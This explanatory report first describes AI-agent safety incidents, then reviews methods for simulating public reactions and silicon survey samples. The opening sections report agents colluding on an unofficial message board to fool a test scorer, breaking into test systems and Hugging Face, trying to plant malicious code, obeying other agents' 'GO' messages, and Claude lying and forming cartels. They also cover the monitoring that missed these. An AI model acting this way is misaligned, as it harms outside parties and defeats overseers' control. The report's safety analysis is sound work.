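On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its security tests. AISI's *Incident Report* says the agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. Cyber Daily reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and in the most serious case one tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that Mythos 5 agents in separate runs used public code repositories to coordinate. The behaviour is therefore not unique to OpenAI's models, although AISI saw it on a far smaller scale.

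In the third case, people directed the agents. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for a cyber espionage campaign. According to Anderson, the hackers had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking parts and gave these to subagents. The agents did what their users asked, so this was misuse of an ordinary orchestrator-subagent arrangement. It is a real example of the theoretical point that a group can be unsafe even if each member's behaviour seems acceptable.

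### Why the agents cooperated

The agents on the board were not a random sample. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most 6 per cent of them. Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents with more tokens for reasoning were also more likely to take part. The participation rate of over 90 per cent applies to agents that were mostly stuck and already breaking the rules, so agents with solvable tasks might have reacted differently.

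Once there, the agents had good reason to work together even if they cared only about their own scores, because they faced the same obstacle and one general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. For example, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software broke into the test system, copied the original and received a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems also became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. A shared habit of seeking reward fits the motives in the table, but it is a weaker explanation for why agents used their budgets on problems that were not theirs.

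OpenAI's further explanation is that the agents had learned to cooperate in training. The company trains its models to give work to subagents and exchange messages with them through an official tool. When it reviewed old training runs, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised a way to exchange messages, and training had then reinforced the behaviour. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about level during the run that OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

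This would explain why agents accepted assignments from strangers so readily. But many things change during a training run, so the rise doesn't prove that practice with subagents caused it. Comparing the model with a similar one trained only to work alone would be a stronger test. Anderson suggests finding out whether Anthropic trains its models the same way, since Mythos 5 agents also coordinated. Anderson would worry less if subagent training were the main cause than if the agents had discovered cooperation as a general strategy for getting rewards.

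Peer influence may have made agents go further than they would have gone alone. The clearest examples are the agent that resumed its attack after the GO message and the volunteers who changed their minds under pressure. But an agent that mentions its peers may be justifying something it would have done anyway, as Anderson also notes. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving similar agents the same impossible tasks and showing some of them a board full of attackers, some a harmless board and some no board. The investigators could not try this with the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

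Selection and shared goals probably explain most of which agents joined and what they were trying to do. They don't explain why an agent would drop its objections when another agent wrote GO, or give up a large budget because others asked. Peer influence explains those cases better, and training to work with subagents may have made the agents more open to that influence.

Because the agents were so alike, Anderson concludes that if one copy of a model starts to misbehave in a certain situation, other copies in the same situation are likely to do the same, so the monitor should be a different model, preferably from a different family. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Sol was a poor choice for analysing the incident. Anderson also expects rogue groups to develop more ambitious goals than their members had, because agents with ambitious goals need more help. The evidence from this incident is mixed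 at best, since the group attacked another company but remained focused on passing a test.

### Objections to the investigation

Critics welcomed the report but objected to the terms of the investigation. They argued that three people with six days and a fixed list of questions could not properly investigate an incident of this size. They asked why the investigation stopped at 13 July, even though the agents later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Some objected to using one of the models involved to read the evidence. Others said nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and would decide whether to invite the same people back after another incident.

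Wijk and colleagues anticipated some of this in the report. They write that they depend on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from allowing outside investigators in. They admit that this affected some of their decisions on drafting, editing and redaction, but stand by their conclusions. They also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where they say so in the report. They accept that the analysis agents could have misled them, but say they could not have examined so much data in the time without AI.

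The critics are right that the report can't explain how the behaviour arose or show how much worse it became after 13 July. The basic facts are better supported, because OpenAI's own report also describes the message board, the division of work and the attack, even though none of these reflects well on the company. But the two reports are not fully independent, since OpenAI supplied the data for both and used the investigators' findings in its own.

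### What OpenAI changed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using another board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July the agents' activity crashed the internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. The tests restarted on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

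After the attack, OpenAI locked away the main model, isolated its test environments further and paused some training. It now requires automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in trial-and-error training or in a test. The most serious alerts go to staff, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

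OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident. Monitoring also helps only if people act on it, and in June they did not. The 30-minute rule addresses that problem more directly than a better monitor would.

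OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. It rewards them for stopping when they recognise that a task is broken, and it is building exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Rewarding models for stopping could remove much of the original motive, since most of the agents on the board had tasks that no model had ever solved. The tendency to break into infrastructure also depends on the agents' instructions and software. In a test that OpenAI created afterwards, it fell more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with those of the public ChatGPT product.

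### Tests and rules for groups

Companies publish safety reports, often called system cards, with their new models. Anderson found hardly any tests of groups of agents in them. The exceptions were Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic tests of group capabilities in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.

The Australian government published the framework by Reid and colleagues on 10 August, three weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The framework sorts groups of agents by who can control them. In the simplest case, one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them. In the second, several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, and none controls the whole. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, which has no central authority. For each case, the framework lists risks, controls and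 who can act. It makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to anything.

The Hugging Face incident began in the simplest case, since OpenAI ran every agent and could have stopped them all. Once the agents were on the open internet, they could reach companies that had not agreed to the test and had no control over it. Hugging Face could protect itself only by blocking the agents from its own systems. An organisation can therefore misclassify its agents if it considers where they are meant to work but overlooks what they can reach.

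### Useful cooperation and collusion

Developers can't solve the problem by training agents to ignore one another, because developers sometimes need agents to communicate. In September, OpenAI relied on large groups of agents that exchanged messages to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI objects only to the unofficial channel and what the agents used it for, not to communication between agents in general.

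Anderson expects every kind of group training to have its own side effects. Agents trained only to cooperate may defer too easily to a group. If developers reward each agent for its own contribution, agents may hide their work or claim credit for someone else's. Training them to compete can make them exploit others. After Anthropic trained Claude to handle business tasks and resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena. According to Anderson, this behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's experiment with contradictory orders shows that agents may also sabotage one another if they hold firmly to their own tasks.

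One partial solution is to let agents learn from other agents' messages but not treat those messages as permission to act. Anthropic's software for agent teams already works this way. The GO message would have had no authority under this rule, but the exposed credentials would still have been on the board, and most of the agents that joined the attack were not waiting for permission.

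## Methods for predicting how people would react to an AI's proposed action

An AI system or its developers could try to predict how people would react to an action before deciding whether the system should take it. Asking real people is more reliable, but it takes time and money, and a widely used system may make thousands of decisions a minute. Since 2023, researchers have designed several ways to use language models in place of some or all of those people.

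These designs predict different kinds of reaction, such as what someone would do after reading an answer, which of two outcomes they would prefer, or what they would object to in a draft. Even a correct prediction doesn't give an AI permission to act, just as the GO message didn't in the Hugging Face attack.

### Learning from recorded mini-publics

A mini-public, such as a citizens' assembly, is a small group of people chosen to mirror a population who study an issue and deliberate on it. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, suggested in *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023) that language models could learn from mini-publics how a society would settle questions about values.

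Developers would first convene real mini-publics, ask them such questions, and train a language model on records of their discussions and conclusions. When a new question came up, the model would simulate a mini-public deliberating on it, writing the participants' arguments and replies and then their conclusion, which would guide the AI system. For example, the real groups might have discussed whether a chatbot may keep a user's secret from their family, but not whether it may do so when the user is 15.

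The aim is to predict people's considered views, not just their first reactions. People can change their minds when they learn more about an issue or hear how it affects others, and an ordinary survey doesn't capture this.

Generalizing from the recorded questions to new ones is difficult. Developers could test this by training on 80 of 100 real deliberations, simulating the other 20 and comparing the conclusions. But success on those 20 would be weak evidence that the simulation works for questions unlike any of the 100, and those are the questions for which it would be most useful. Leike described an idea but reported no experiment. The later designs are all narrower, and most leave out the deliberation.

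### Rehearsing the consequences of a reply

A method called MATRIX needs no data from the public. Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, have one model play everyone whom its reply might affect. (A monopolylogue is a performance in which one actor plays all the parts.) The method has five steps:

1. The model drafts a reply to a user's request.
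2. It invents a cast, made up of the user, other people whom the reply might affect, and relevant objects such as a bank. The tests allowed at most four roles and twelve interactions.
3. It breaks the draft into actions. The simulated user carries them out one at a time, and the other characters react.
4. The same model also acts as a referee. It rejects impossible actions, notes possible harm, updates the objects and decides which characters would know what has happened.
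5. When no character has anything more to do, the model summarises the scene, criticises its draft in the light of the summary, and revises it.

Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages, and the draft reply explains how to install spyware. In the scene, the simulated user installs it. The referee doesn't tell the partner about it, but the partner later finds the program and moves out. The revised reply might then refuse to help with the spyware and suggest talking to the partner instead.

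Simulating a scene for every request is slow, so Pang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the results, the simulated scenes, and 6,000 helpful and 6,000 harmful examples. The fine-tuned model answers without running a simulation.

The tests date from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. The main model was a 30-billion-parameter version of Wizard-Vicuna without safety training. GPT-4 compared pairs of replies to 100 requests from each of four datasets, most of which contain harmful requests. It preferred replies revised with MATRIX to the model's ordinary replies in 81 to 91 per cent of comparisons, and to replies revised according to fixed written rules in 80 to 94 per cent. In a separate test with 875 human ratings, volunteers preferred a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4 on one of the datasets. This shows that a small model could handle harmful requests well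 by the standards of the time, but not that it was better than GPT-4 in general.

The judges rated the final replies and did not compare the invented reactions with those of real people. An unrealistic scene might still improve a reply just by making the model consider possible harm. Pang and colleagues say that MATRIX activates what the model already knows about social norms and does not create new knowledge. However, more roles and interactions led to more harmless replies, which suggests that the content of the scene mattered. Longer scenes also use more computing.

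A model fine-tuned only on the harmless replies beat the original in 89.3 per cent of comparisons, but in only 21.4 per cent when it ran the simulation again before answering. Adding helpful replies and simulated scenes to the training data raised the win rate with simulation to 95.6 per cent. Training a model to give safe answers may have made it worse at playing people who behave badly, which these simulations require.

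### Votes from simulated citizens

The model invents the characters in MATRIX, so they may not resemble the population. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) based their simulated people on census data instead. They wanted to change a model's own preferences, because they had found some that few people would endorse. For example, GPT-4o's choices between pairs of outcomes implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They proposed a citizens' assembly as a better source of preferences and simulated one.

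Each question offers two outcomes, such as "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "A new species is discovered in the Amazon rainforest". For every question, the software draws six profiles from the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey, with each person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. It adds a party, Democrat or Republican, at random. The model Llama 3.3 70B then votes as each of the six people. With *K* voters, the target for training is the share who choose the first outcome:

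*p* = (votes for the first outcome)/*K*

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, learns to reproduce these shares. If it chooses the first outcome with probability *q* and the second with probability 1 − *q*, the training process tries to minimise

loss = −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)

Suppose four of the six personas prefer the fall in poverty, so *p* is 0.67. If the small model chooses that outcome 90 per cent of the time, the loss is 0.84. The loss is lowest, at 0.64, when the model chooses that outcome 67 per cent of the time. The model therefore learns to match the personas' split rather than always choose what the majority prefers. A second term in the loss penalises changes in how the model processes ordinary text, which helps it keep its other abilities.

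After training on 10,196 questions, the small model agreed with the personas' majority on 90.6 per cent of 2,550 test questions, up from 73.2 per cent. The test was fairly easy because it consisted mostly of new pairings of the same 373 outcomes used in training, each of which appeared in about 55 training questions on average. Mazeika and colleagues also found less political bias in the model's preferences about US policies, which is some evidence of a broader effect.

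The 90.6 per cent figure measures agreement with simulated voters, and several design choices affected how they voted. Personas were assigned a party at random, so one from Wyoming was as likely to be a Democrat as one from Vermont. None were independents. The prompt told the model not to assume far-left views for Democrats and not to assume moderate views for Republicans. These instructions may have moved the simulated electorate to the right, which could explain part of the change in the trained model's politics.

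Six voters is also a small sample. If 60 per cent of a large simulated population preferred the first outcome, a random six would have a majority for the second about 18 per cent of the time and would tie about 28 per cent of the time. Training on thousands of questions averages out much of this noise, but it can't remove errors that all the personas share because the same model generates their votes.

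The personas also vote alone, without hearing experts or exchanging arguments. Despite its name, the simulated assembly is closer to an opinion poll.

### Scoring actions by their predicted effects

Knowing which outcomes people prefer doesn't tell an AI system which action will bring them about. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, propose a decision rule that connects the two. In its general form, it chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

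Σ *P*(*x* | *a*) φ(*x*, *w*)

where the sum covers the possible futures *x*. *P*(*x* | *a*) is the probability that the action leads to a particular future, and φ measures how well that future fits what people want, *w*. The full rule also adds up the results over time.

No system can list every possible future, so Konya and colleagues suggest an approximation that uses language models. People rate statements about the future, and the system combines their ratings into a level of support *W* for each statement, between −1 and 1. For each possible action, the system prompts a model to predict the effects, then uses a second prompt to score how well those effects fit each statement, again from −1 to 1. It multiplies each fit score by the support for that statement, adds up the results for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

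In a hypothetical example, a system that runs a town's water supply has to save water during a drought. It can ban garden watering or lower the pressure at night.

| Statement | Support | Fit of watering ban | Fit of lower pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardens and parks stay green | 0.4 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Firefighters always have enough water | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Total score** | | **0.09** | **−0.49** |

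The ban scores 0.4 × (−0.9) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09, so the system chooses it. But simple addition makes the result depend on which statements people happen to submit. If people submitted the statement about gardens in three different wordings, the ban would score −0.63 and lower pressure −0.57, so the system would lower the pressure even though nobody's views had changed.

The rule uses what people have already said they want instead of simulating their reaction to the action itself. This has an advantage over asking people to rate actions directly, since they may misjudge what an action would lead to. Their ratings of outcomes can also apply to actions nobody had thought of when people gave the ratings. But the score can be no better than the prediction of the action's effects. If the model wrongly predicts that lower water pressure won't affect fire hydrants, perfect information about public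 opinion won't correct the choice.

Most of the ratings will also be missing. Konya and colleagues calculate that if everyone on Earth submitted one statement and then spent a year rating statements, at ten seconds each, they would complete only 0.04 per cent of the possible ratings. They therefore propose that another model predict how each person would have rated the rest. Developers could check these predictions against real ratings held back from the model, and participants could inspect the votes predicted for them.

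People who rate statements should know what their ratings will do. Konya and colleagues give an example with two actions and two statements, in which the first action fulfils the first statement and the second action fulfils the second. They prove that a vote for the first statement always improves the standing of the first action relative to the second. Voters can therefore expect this effect, as long as a system actually uses the scores to make decisions.

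The rule does not specify how to combine different people's wishes, and Konya and colleagues do not say which method is right. With a plain average, an action that slightly pleases 95 people (0.1 each) and is as bad as possible for the other five (−1 each) still gets a positive score of 0.045. In a statement of reservations added to the paper, co-author Aviv Ovadya supports its general aims but warns that the phrase "the will of humanity" could suggest that humanity has one coherent set of goals. Ovadya also worries that developers might consider polling sufficient, without the information and context that deliberation provides.

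In a toy experiment, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to score chatbot replies against some example statements. The replies were to a few prompts, including one about abortion and one about taking LSD. The experiment shows that a program can carry out the calculation, but not that the scores match what people want.

### Standing in for particular people

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues trained models to represent particular people, using discussions among 2,290 people in the UK. A persona based on census data, by contrast, doesn't have to match any real individual.

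Groups of three to five people considered a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. Each person wrote an opinion, and an AI mediator combined the opinions into a draft statement that the group might agree on. The participants then critiqued the draft, and the mediator revised it. The participants did not see one another's texts. In the experiment, a digital representative replaced a person only at the critique stage, after the person had already supplied the main part of their view. The representative received the question, the draft, the person's opinion and sometimes further information about them.

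Jarrett and colleagues argue that a representative doesn't need to reproduce a person's exact words. What matters is whether the group ends up with an equally acceptable result. If *Q* is a participant's approval of the final statement, the error is the difference between

E[*Q* | the person takes part] and E[*Q* | the representative takes part]

where E is the average over many runs. The full definition takes the largest such difference over a range of mediators and measures of approval, so that a representative can't pass merely because one mediator is forgiving.

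One participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. A fine-tuned model with 30 billion parameters produced the same objection, while one with 1 billion parameters agreed with the draft without raising the concern. The larger model may not have had to predict much, though, because the participant wrote in their critique that they had already made this point earlier.

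The researchers tested the models on 462 people whose data they had not used for training. Replacing people's critiques with critiques from fine-tuned models lowered predicted approval little or not at all, even when models replaced everyone in the group. Models without fine-tuning did clearly worse. However, another model estimated the approval, and the researchers did not ask participants whether the critiques represented them.

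Measuring only the result can also hide poor representation of people with unusual views. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that their mediator tended to disregard critiques that differed from the rest. If the mediator ignores someone's objection anyway, a representative that leaves it out will lead to the same final statement and look accurate. The definition covers several mediators, which guards against this, but the experiment used only one.

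Habermolt, a public website, gives agents a larger role and lets users correct them (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *HABERMOLT*). An agent interviews its user and writes a memory file about their views. It looks through the open discussions at intervals the user chooses and joins those it has enough information for. Even if the user is absent, it writes an opinion on their behalf, may propose a statement for the group to adopt, and ranks all the proposed statements.

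The site picks a winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares every pair of statements by how many agents prefer each one. If the results form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method uses the sizes of the victories to decide. When someone adds a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every ranking until the agents revise their rankings. Until then, the result can include preferences that no user or agent has expressed.

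Users can read and edit the memory file, and can change or withdraw anything the agent has written. A weekly email points them to the recent action that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. But of 91 users with an opinion submitted by an agent hosted on the site, only eight had revised one. Low and colleagues can't tell whether this is because the agents were usually right or because few users checked. Correcting the memory file affects only future contributions, so opinions based on the mistake stay in older discussions.

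The agents seem to have expressed the model's views as well as their users'. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user's involvement began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues measured how similar opinions in the same discussion were, on a scale where 1 means the same. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, and those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. However, only 33 opinions were written after an interview, and users who agreed to one may have had more distinctive views to begin with. Longer memory files did not make opinions more distinctive.

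The researchers also compared Habermolt's winning statements with statements that a single model wrote from the same opinions. Two other models judged which statement represented each user better. Habermolt's won 62 per cent of the clear decisions according to a GPT model and 93 per cent according to a Claude model. The judges disagreed far more about statements from a model told to be specific. These won 26 per cent according to the GPT judge and 87 per cent according to the Claude judge. Low and colleagues conclude that specific statements represent people less well, but the judges disagreed so much that the researchers would need to ask the users to confirm this.

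### Trying out AI policies in stories

The same approach can help people decide how to regulate AI. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) uses it to search for promising combinations of measures against political manipulation, unemployment and sensational news caused by generative AI.

The method starts with three short stories for each harm, set in the United States about five years in the future. Members of the public had already read the stories and suggested measures, each naming who should act and what they should do. One measure is for news publishers to disclose their use of AI, and another is for schools to teach digital literacy. There are 31 measures against political manipulation, which gives 2³¹ (more than two billion) possible combinations.

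To assess a combination, a language model rewrites each story as if those measures were in force. Another model, adjusted to match earlier ratings by the public, then judges how severe the harm in the new version is and how many people it affects. The combination receives a score of

*F* = *αM* − *βC* + *γD*

*M* is the reduction in perceived harm, *C* is the cost of the measures and *D* is the public's support for them. Policymakers choose the weights *α*, *β* and *γ*. To calculate *M*, Barnett and colleagues use two ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, giving severity a weight of 0.65 and the number of people affected a weight of 0.35. If a set of measures lowers the severity rating from 4.0 to 3.2 and the rating for people affected from 3.5 to 3.1, *M* is 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.66.

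The other two quantities come from human judgments. The researchers, who include specialists in policy, law and journalism, estimated the cost of each measure, with only moderate agreement. Members of the public rated how much they agreed with each measure and how high a priority it should be. Disclosure by news publishers scored well on both quantities, with the lowest possible cost and full agreement. Legal action against news organisations that spread false stories had fairly strong support, but at least one of the researchers considered it legally or technically unworkable.

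There are too many combinations to try them all, so a genetic algorithm searches for good ones. It scores some combinations, keeps the better ones, mixes and alters them, and repeats. It selected only a few cheap and popular measures when the three parts of the score had equal weight, but many more measures when reducing harm had the most weight.

Barnett and colleagues stress that they measure perceived rather than actual harm reduction. The rewritten story is the weak point, because if the model tends to assume that regulation works, the new version will describe less harm, and even a perfect imitation of the public's ratings will make the policy look effective. The researchers would use the results to choose options for closer study, not to make the final decision.

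### How the designs compare

The table compares the designs by whose reaction they predict, what the reaction is to, what data they use, and whether real people can correct the prediction.

| Design | Whose reaction | To what | Data | Correction by real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike's proposal | A simulated mini-public | A new question about values | Records of real mini-publics | Indirect, through further mini-publics |
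| MATRIX | Characters the model invents | A user acting on a draft reply | The model's general training | None |
| Simulated citizen assembly | Personas with census profiles | A choice between two outcomes | Census profiles, random parties and the model's general training | None |
| Decision rule of Konya and colleagues | People who rated statements | The predicted effects of an action | Their ratings, with gaps filled by a model | Possible in principle, by inspecting predicted votes and adding ratings |
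| Digital representatives | Particular participants | A draft group statement | Their opinions, and other people's past critiques | None in the experiment |
| Habermolt | Its users | Public issues and proposed statements | Interviews and memory files | Yes, but few users do it |
| Policy simulation by Barnett and colleagues | Members of the public rating harm | A story in which a policy is in force | Earlier public ratings of stories | None in the scoring |

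Only MATRIX and the decision rule start from an action an AI system is considering. The simulated assembly changes a model's preferences in advance, and the digital representatives and Habermolt help groups of people settle on a statement. An AI system could submit its plans to a site like Habermolt, but Low and colleagues do not describe this use.

Habermolt is also the only one of the seven that is open to the public. Low and colleagues launched it to study how this kind of delegation works, and it had 159 agents and 140 discussions when they wrote their report. Leike's proposal is an idea, the decision rule is a sketch with a toy test, and the other four are research prototypes. Konya and colleagues mention systems that have influenced real decisions, such as Polis, which helped shape Taiwan's rules on ride-sharing, and Remesh, which supported the United Nations' peace efforts in Libya.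 But those systems collected real participants' views instead of simulating their reactions.

Comparisons with real surveys can test how accurately models imitate the public. But accuracy on average would not be enough if a system uses the predictions to choose among many actions. Suppose it considers 100 actions that people would like equally well, and its predictions of their approval have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The action with the highest prediction will, on average, look about 25 points more popular than it is, because it is the one whose approval the system overestimated most. A search through billions of combinations, like the one for AI policies, is especially prone to this problem.

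A system that seeks approval could also try to change people's views instead of its own plans. Konya and colleagues list this among their unsolved problems, because anyone who wants to control such a system would gain by influencing the public whose wishes it follows. More accurate predictions would not prevent this, and could make it easier to find messages that persuade people.

Asking real people about the few best options would catch many of the errors that come from choosing the option with the highest prediction. Barnett and colleagues suggest using their results as a starting point for deliberation. Jarrett and colleagues likewise intend their representatives to be used for testing ways of making group decisions, and insist that real people evaluate the results.

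## Simulated answers compared with real surveys

Several designs in the previous section rely on a model to answer as members of the public would. The most direct test is to ask a model and real people the same questions. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports that simulated answers to nearly 300 questions were off by an average of 12 percentage points. Other tests from 2026 found much smaller errors on a few familiar questions. Some also found that simulated answers can be useful even when the percentages are wrong.

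### How researchers make a silicon sample

A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that a model produces while speaking for many personas. The centre created a "digital twin" for each person who had answered one of three surveys between January and April 2026, which gave between 3,398 and 6,700 twins per survey. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The researchers write a profile of each person from their age, education, race, income, county, past votes and other characteristics. They add 71 answers that the same person gave in a 2025 survey about political values.
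2. GPT-5.1 adds notes, in the role of a social scientist, on what the profile implies about the person.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the profile and answers the questionnaire one question at a time, in the order the person saw. Each answer goes back into the prompt so that later answers can be consistent with it.
4. The researchers weight the answers as in an ordinary survey, so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population.

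A cheaper option is to ask a model directly what percentage of the public would choose each answer. Pew Research Center says earlier research found this generally more accurate than using twins, so a model can probably get below the 12-point error on national averages. The centre used twins anyway because they show which people and questions a model gets wrong.

### What counts as a match

A question about abortion shows why one measure is not enough. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) used two models to simulate the same 6,700 people. The figures are percentages.

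| | Legal in all cases | Legal in most | Illegal in most | Illegal in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 23 | 37 | 28 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 49 | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16 | 32 | 49 | 4 |

The usual summary is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gaps between simulated and real percentages. The gaps for Opus are 10, 12, 9 and 11 points, an average of 10.5. GPT-5.1 is slightly better, averaging 10.0. But Opus correctly shows a majority for legal abortion (62 per cent, compared with 60 in reality), while GPT-5.1 shows only 48 per cent.

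Researchers also look at the spread of answers. About one American in nine would ban abortion in all cases, but none of the Opus twins gave that answer.

Researchers can measure differences between groups by calculating how much of the variation in answers group membership explains. Suppose a population is half Democrats and half Republicans, and 55 per cent of one party and 45 per cent of the other trust banks. The overall average is 50 per cent, so the variance of the answers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each party is 0.05 away from that average, so party explains 0.05²/0.25 = 1 per cent of the variation. If a simulation gives 90 and 10 per cent instead, party explains 0.4²/0.25 = 64 per cent, even though the overall average is still correct.

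The strictest test compares each simulated answer with the real person's answer. A model can score better on this test by misrepresenting the spread of answers. If 60 per cent of people with a certain profile say yes, a model that always answers yes for that profile is right 60 per cent of the time but never produces a no. A model that answers yes at random 60 per cent of the time reproduces the split but matches only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of individuals.

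### The first results

Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 descriptions of thousands of people who took part in American election surveys between 2012 and 2020, and had it predict their votes. The predictions matched 90 per cent of the actual votes, according to *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, a report from the American polling firm Verasight. Votes are a favourable case because party and ideology predict them so well. The model's training data may also have included information about those elections.

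Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that language models' answers resembled those of some demographic groups more than others. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to answer survey questions as different personas. Its answers varied far less than real people's, and the same prompt gave different results over a three-month period, according to Verasight's summary of the study.

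### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Later tests suggest that the accuracy of the averages depends heavily on the question. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) compared the answers of 2,000 people surveyed by Verasight with those of personas running on GPT-5.2. The average error across 52 questions submitted by other researchers was 14.5 points, and by topic it ranged from 12.1 for politics to 23.4 for health care.

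*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes how the firm then tried to build the best silicon sample it could. It took 1,000 profiles from census data and used about 15,000 earlier interviews to estimate each one's party, ideology, past vote, finances and news habits. GPT-5.4 then assigned a probability to every possible answer. The average error over 16 political questions fell to 6.6 points. The error was 1.8 points on voting intentions for Congress and 2.1 on approval of President Trump, about the same as a second poll of 1,000 people would have had. But it was 12.8 points on how much people had heard about the American military strike in Venezuela.

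A new topic does not always cause a large error. The error on a question about the war with Iran, which had begun only months before, was 4.6 points, perhaps because people's answers largely followed party lines. Morris and colleagues conclude that the method works when stable political identity predicts the answer.

Pew Research Center's twins did much worse on presidential approval. *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that real approval fell from 37 per cent in January to 34 in April, while the twins gave 46 per cent both times. Real approval was last that high in February 2025, at 47 per cent. Verasight's personas may have done better because the interviews used to build them ran until March 2026. Verasight also compared its results with answers from the same pool of interviews, which made the test easier.

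Both organisations have a stake in the outcome. Verasight sells surveys of real people. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?*, Courtney Kennedy rejects replacing respondents with AI on principle, even if AI becomes more accurate. However, university researchers have found many of the same errors, and Verasight published successes as well as failures.

### Missing answers

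On 47 per cent of the questions in the centre's test, there was at least one answer that no twin chose. This never happened in the three human surveys, according to Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026). For example, 98 per cent of twins believed that China gains more than the United States from trade between them. Among real respondents, 42 per cent believed this and 19 per cent weren't sure.

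In a more extreme case, every simulated respondent in the tables Verasight published with Morris and Leff's study called an undergraduate degree "somewhat important" in today's job market. Only 43 per cent of real respondents chose that answer, and the rest gave answers across all four alternatives.

Simulated people also answer factual questions too accurately. Of the twins, 98 per cent correctly identified a right that the First Amendment guarantees, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. Aher and colleagues found the same problem in 2023 with a question about the melting point of aluminium. Where a "not sure" option was available, people chose it about four times as often as the twins did.

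Different models under-represent different parts of the public. GPT-5.1 tended to give answers near the ends of a scale, while Opus tended towards the middle. Among people who had voted for Trump in 2024, 65 per cent approved of him very strongly, but GPT-5.1 put this at 88 per cent and Opus at 46 per cent. An organisation using only one of the models would not know which way its results were skewed.

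### Exaggerated differences between groups

Silicon samples often make a view that is common within a group look nearly universal. In the test by Pew Research Center, 97 per cent of Hispanic twins were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 43 per cent of Hispanic adults. Among Democrats, 86 per cent of twins considered billionaires bad for the country, compared with 45 per cent of real Democrats.

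Simulated answers can exaggerate differences between income groups. Verasight asked people how often they had found it easy to get the health care they needed. Among those earning less than $50,000, 73 per cent answered "always" or "usually", compared with 84 per cent of those earning more than $150,000. In the simulation, the figures were 0 and 96 per cent.

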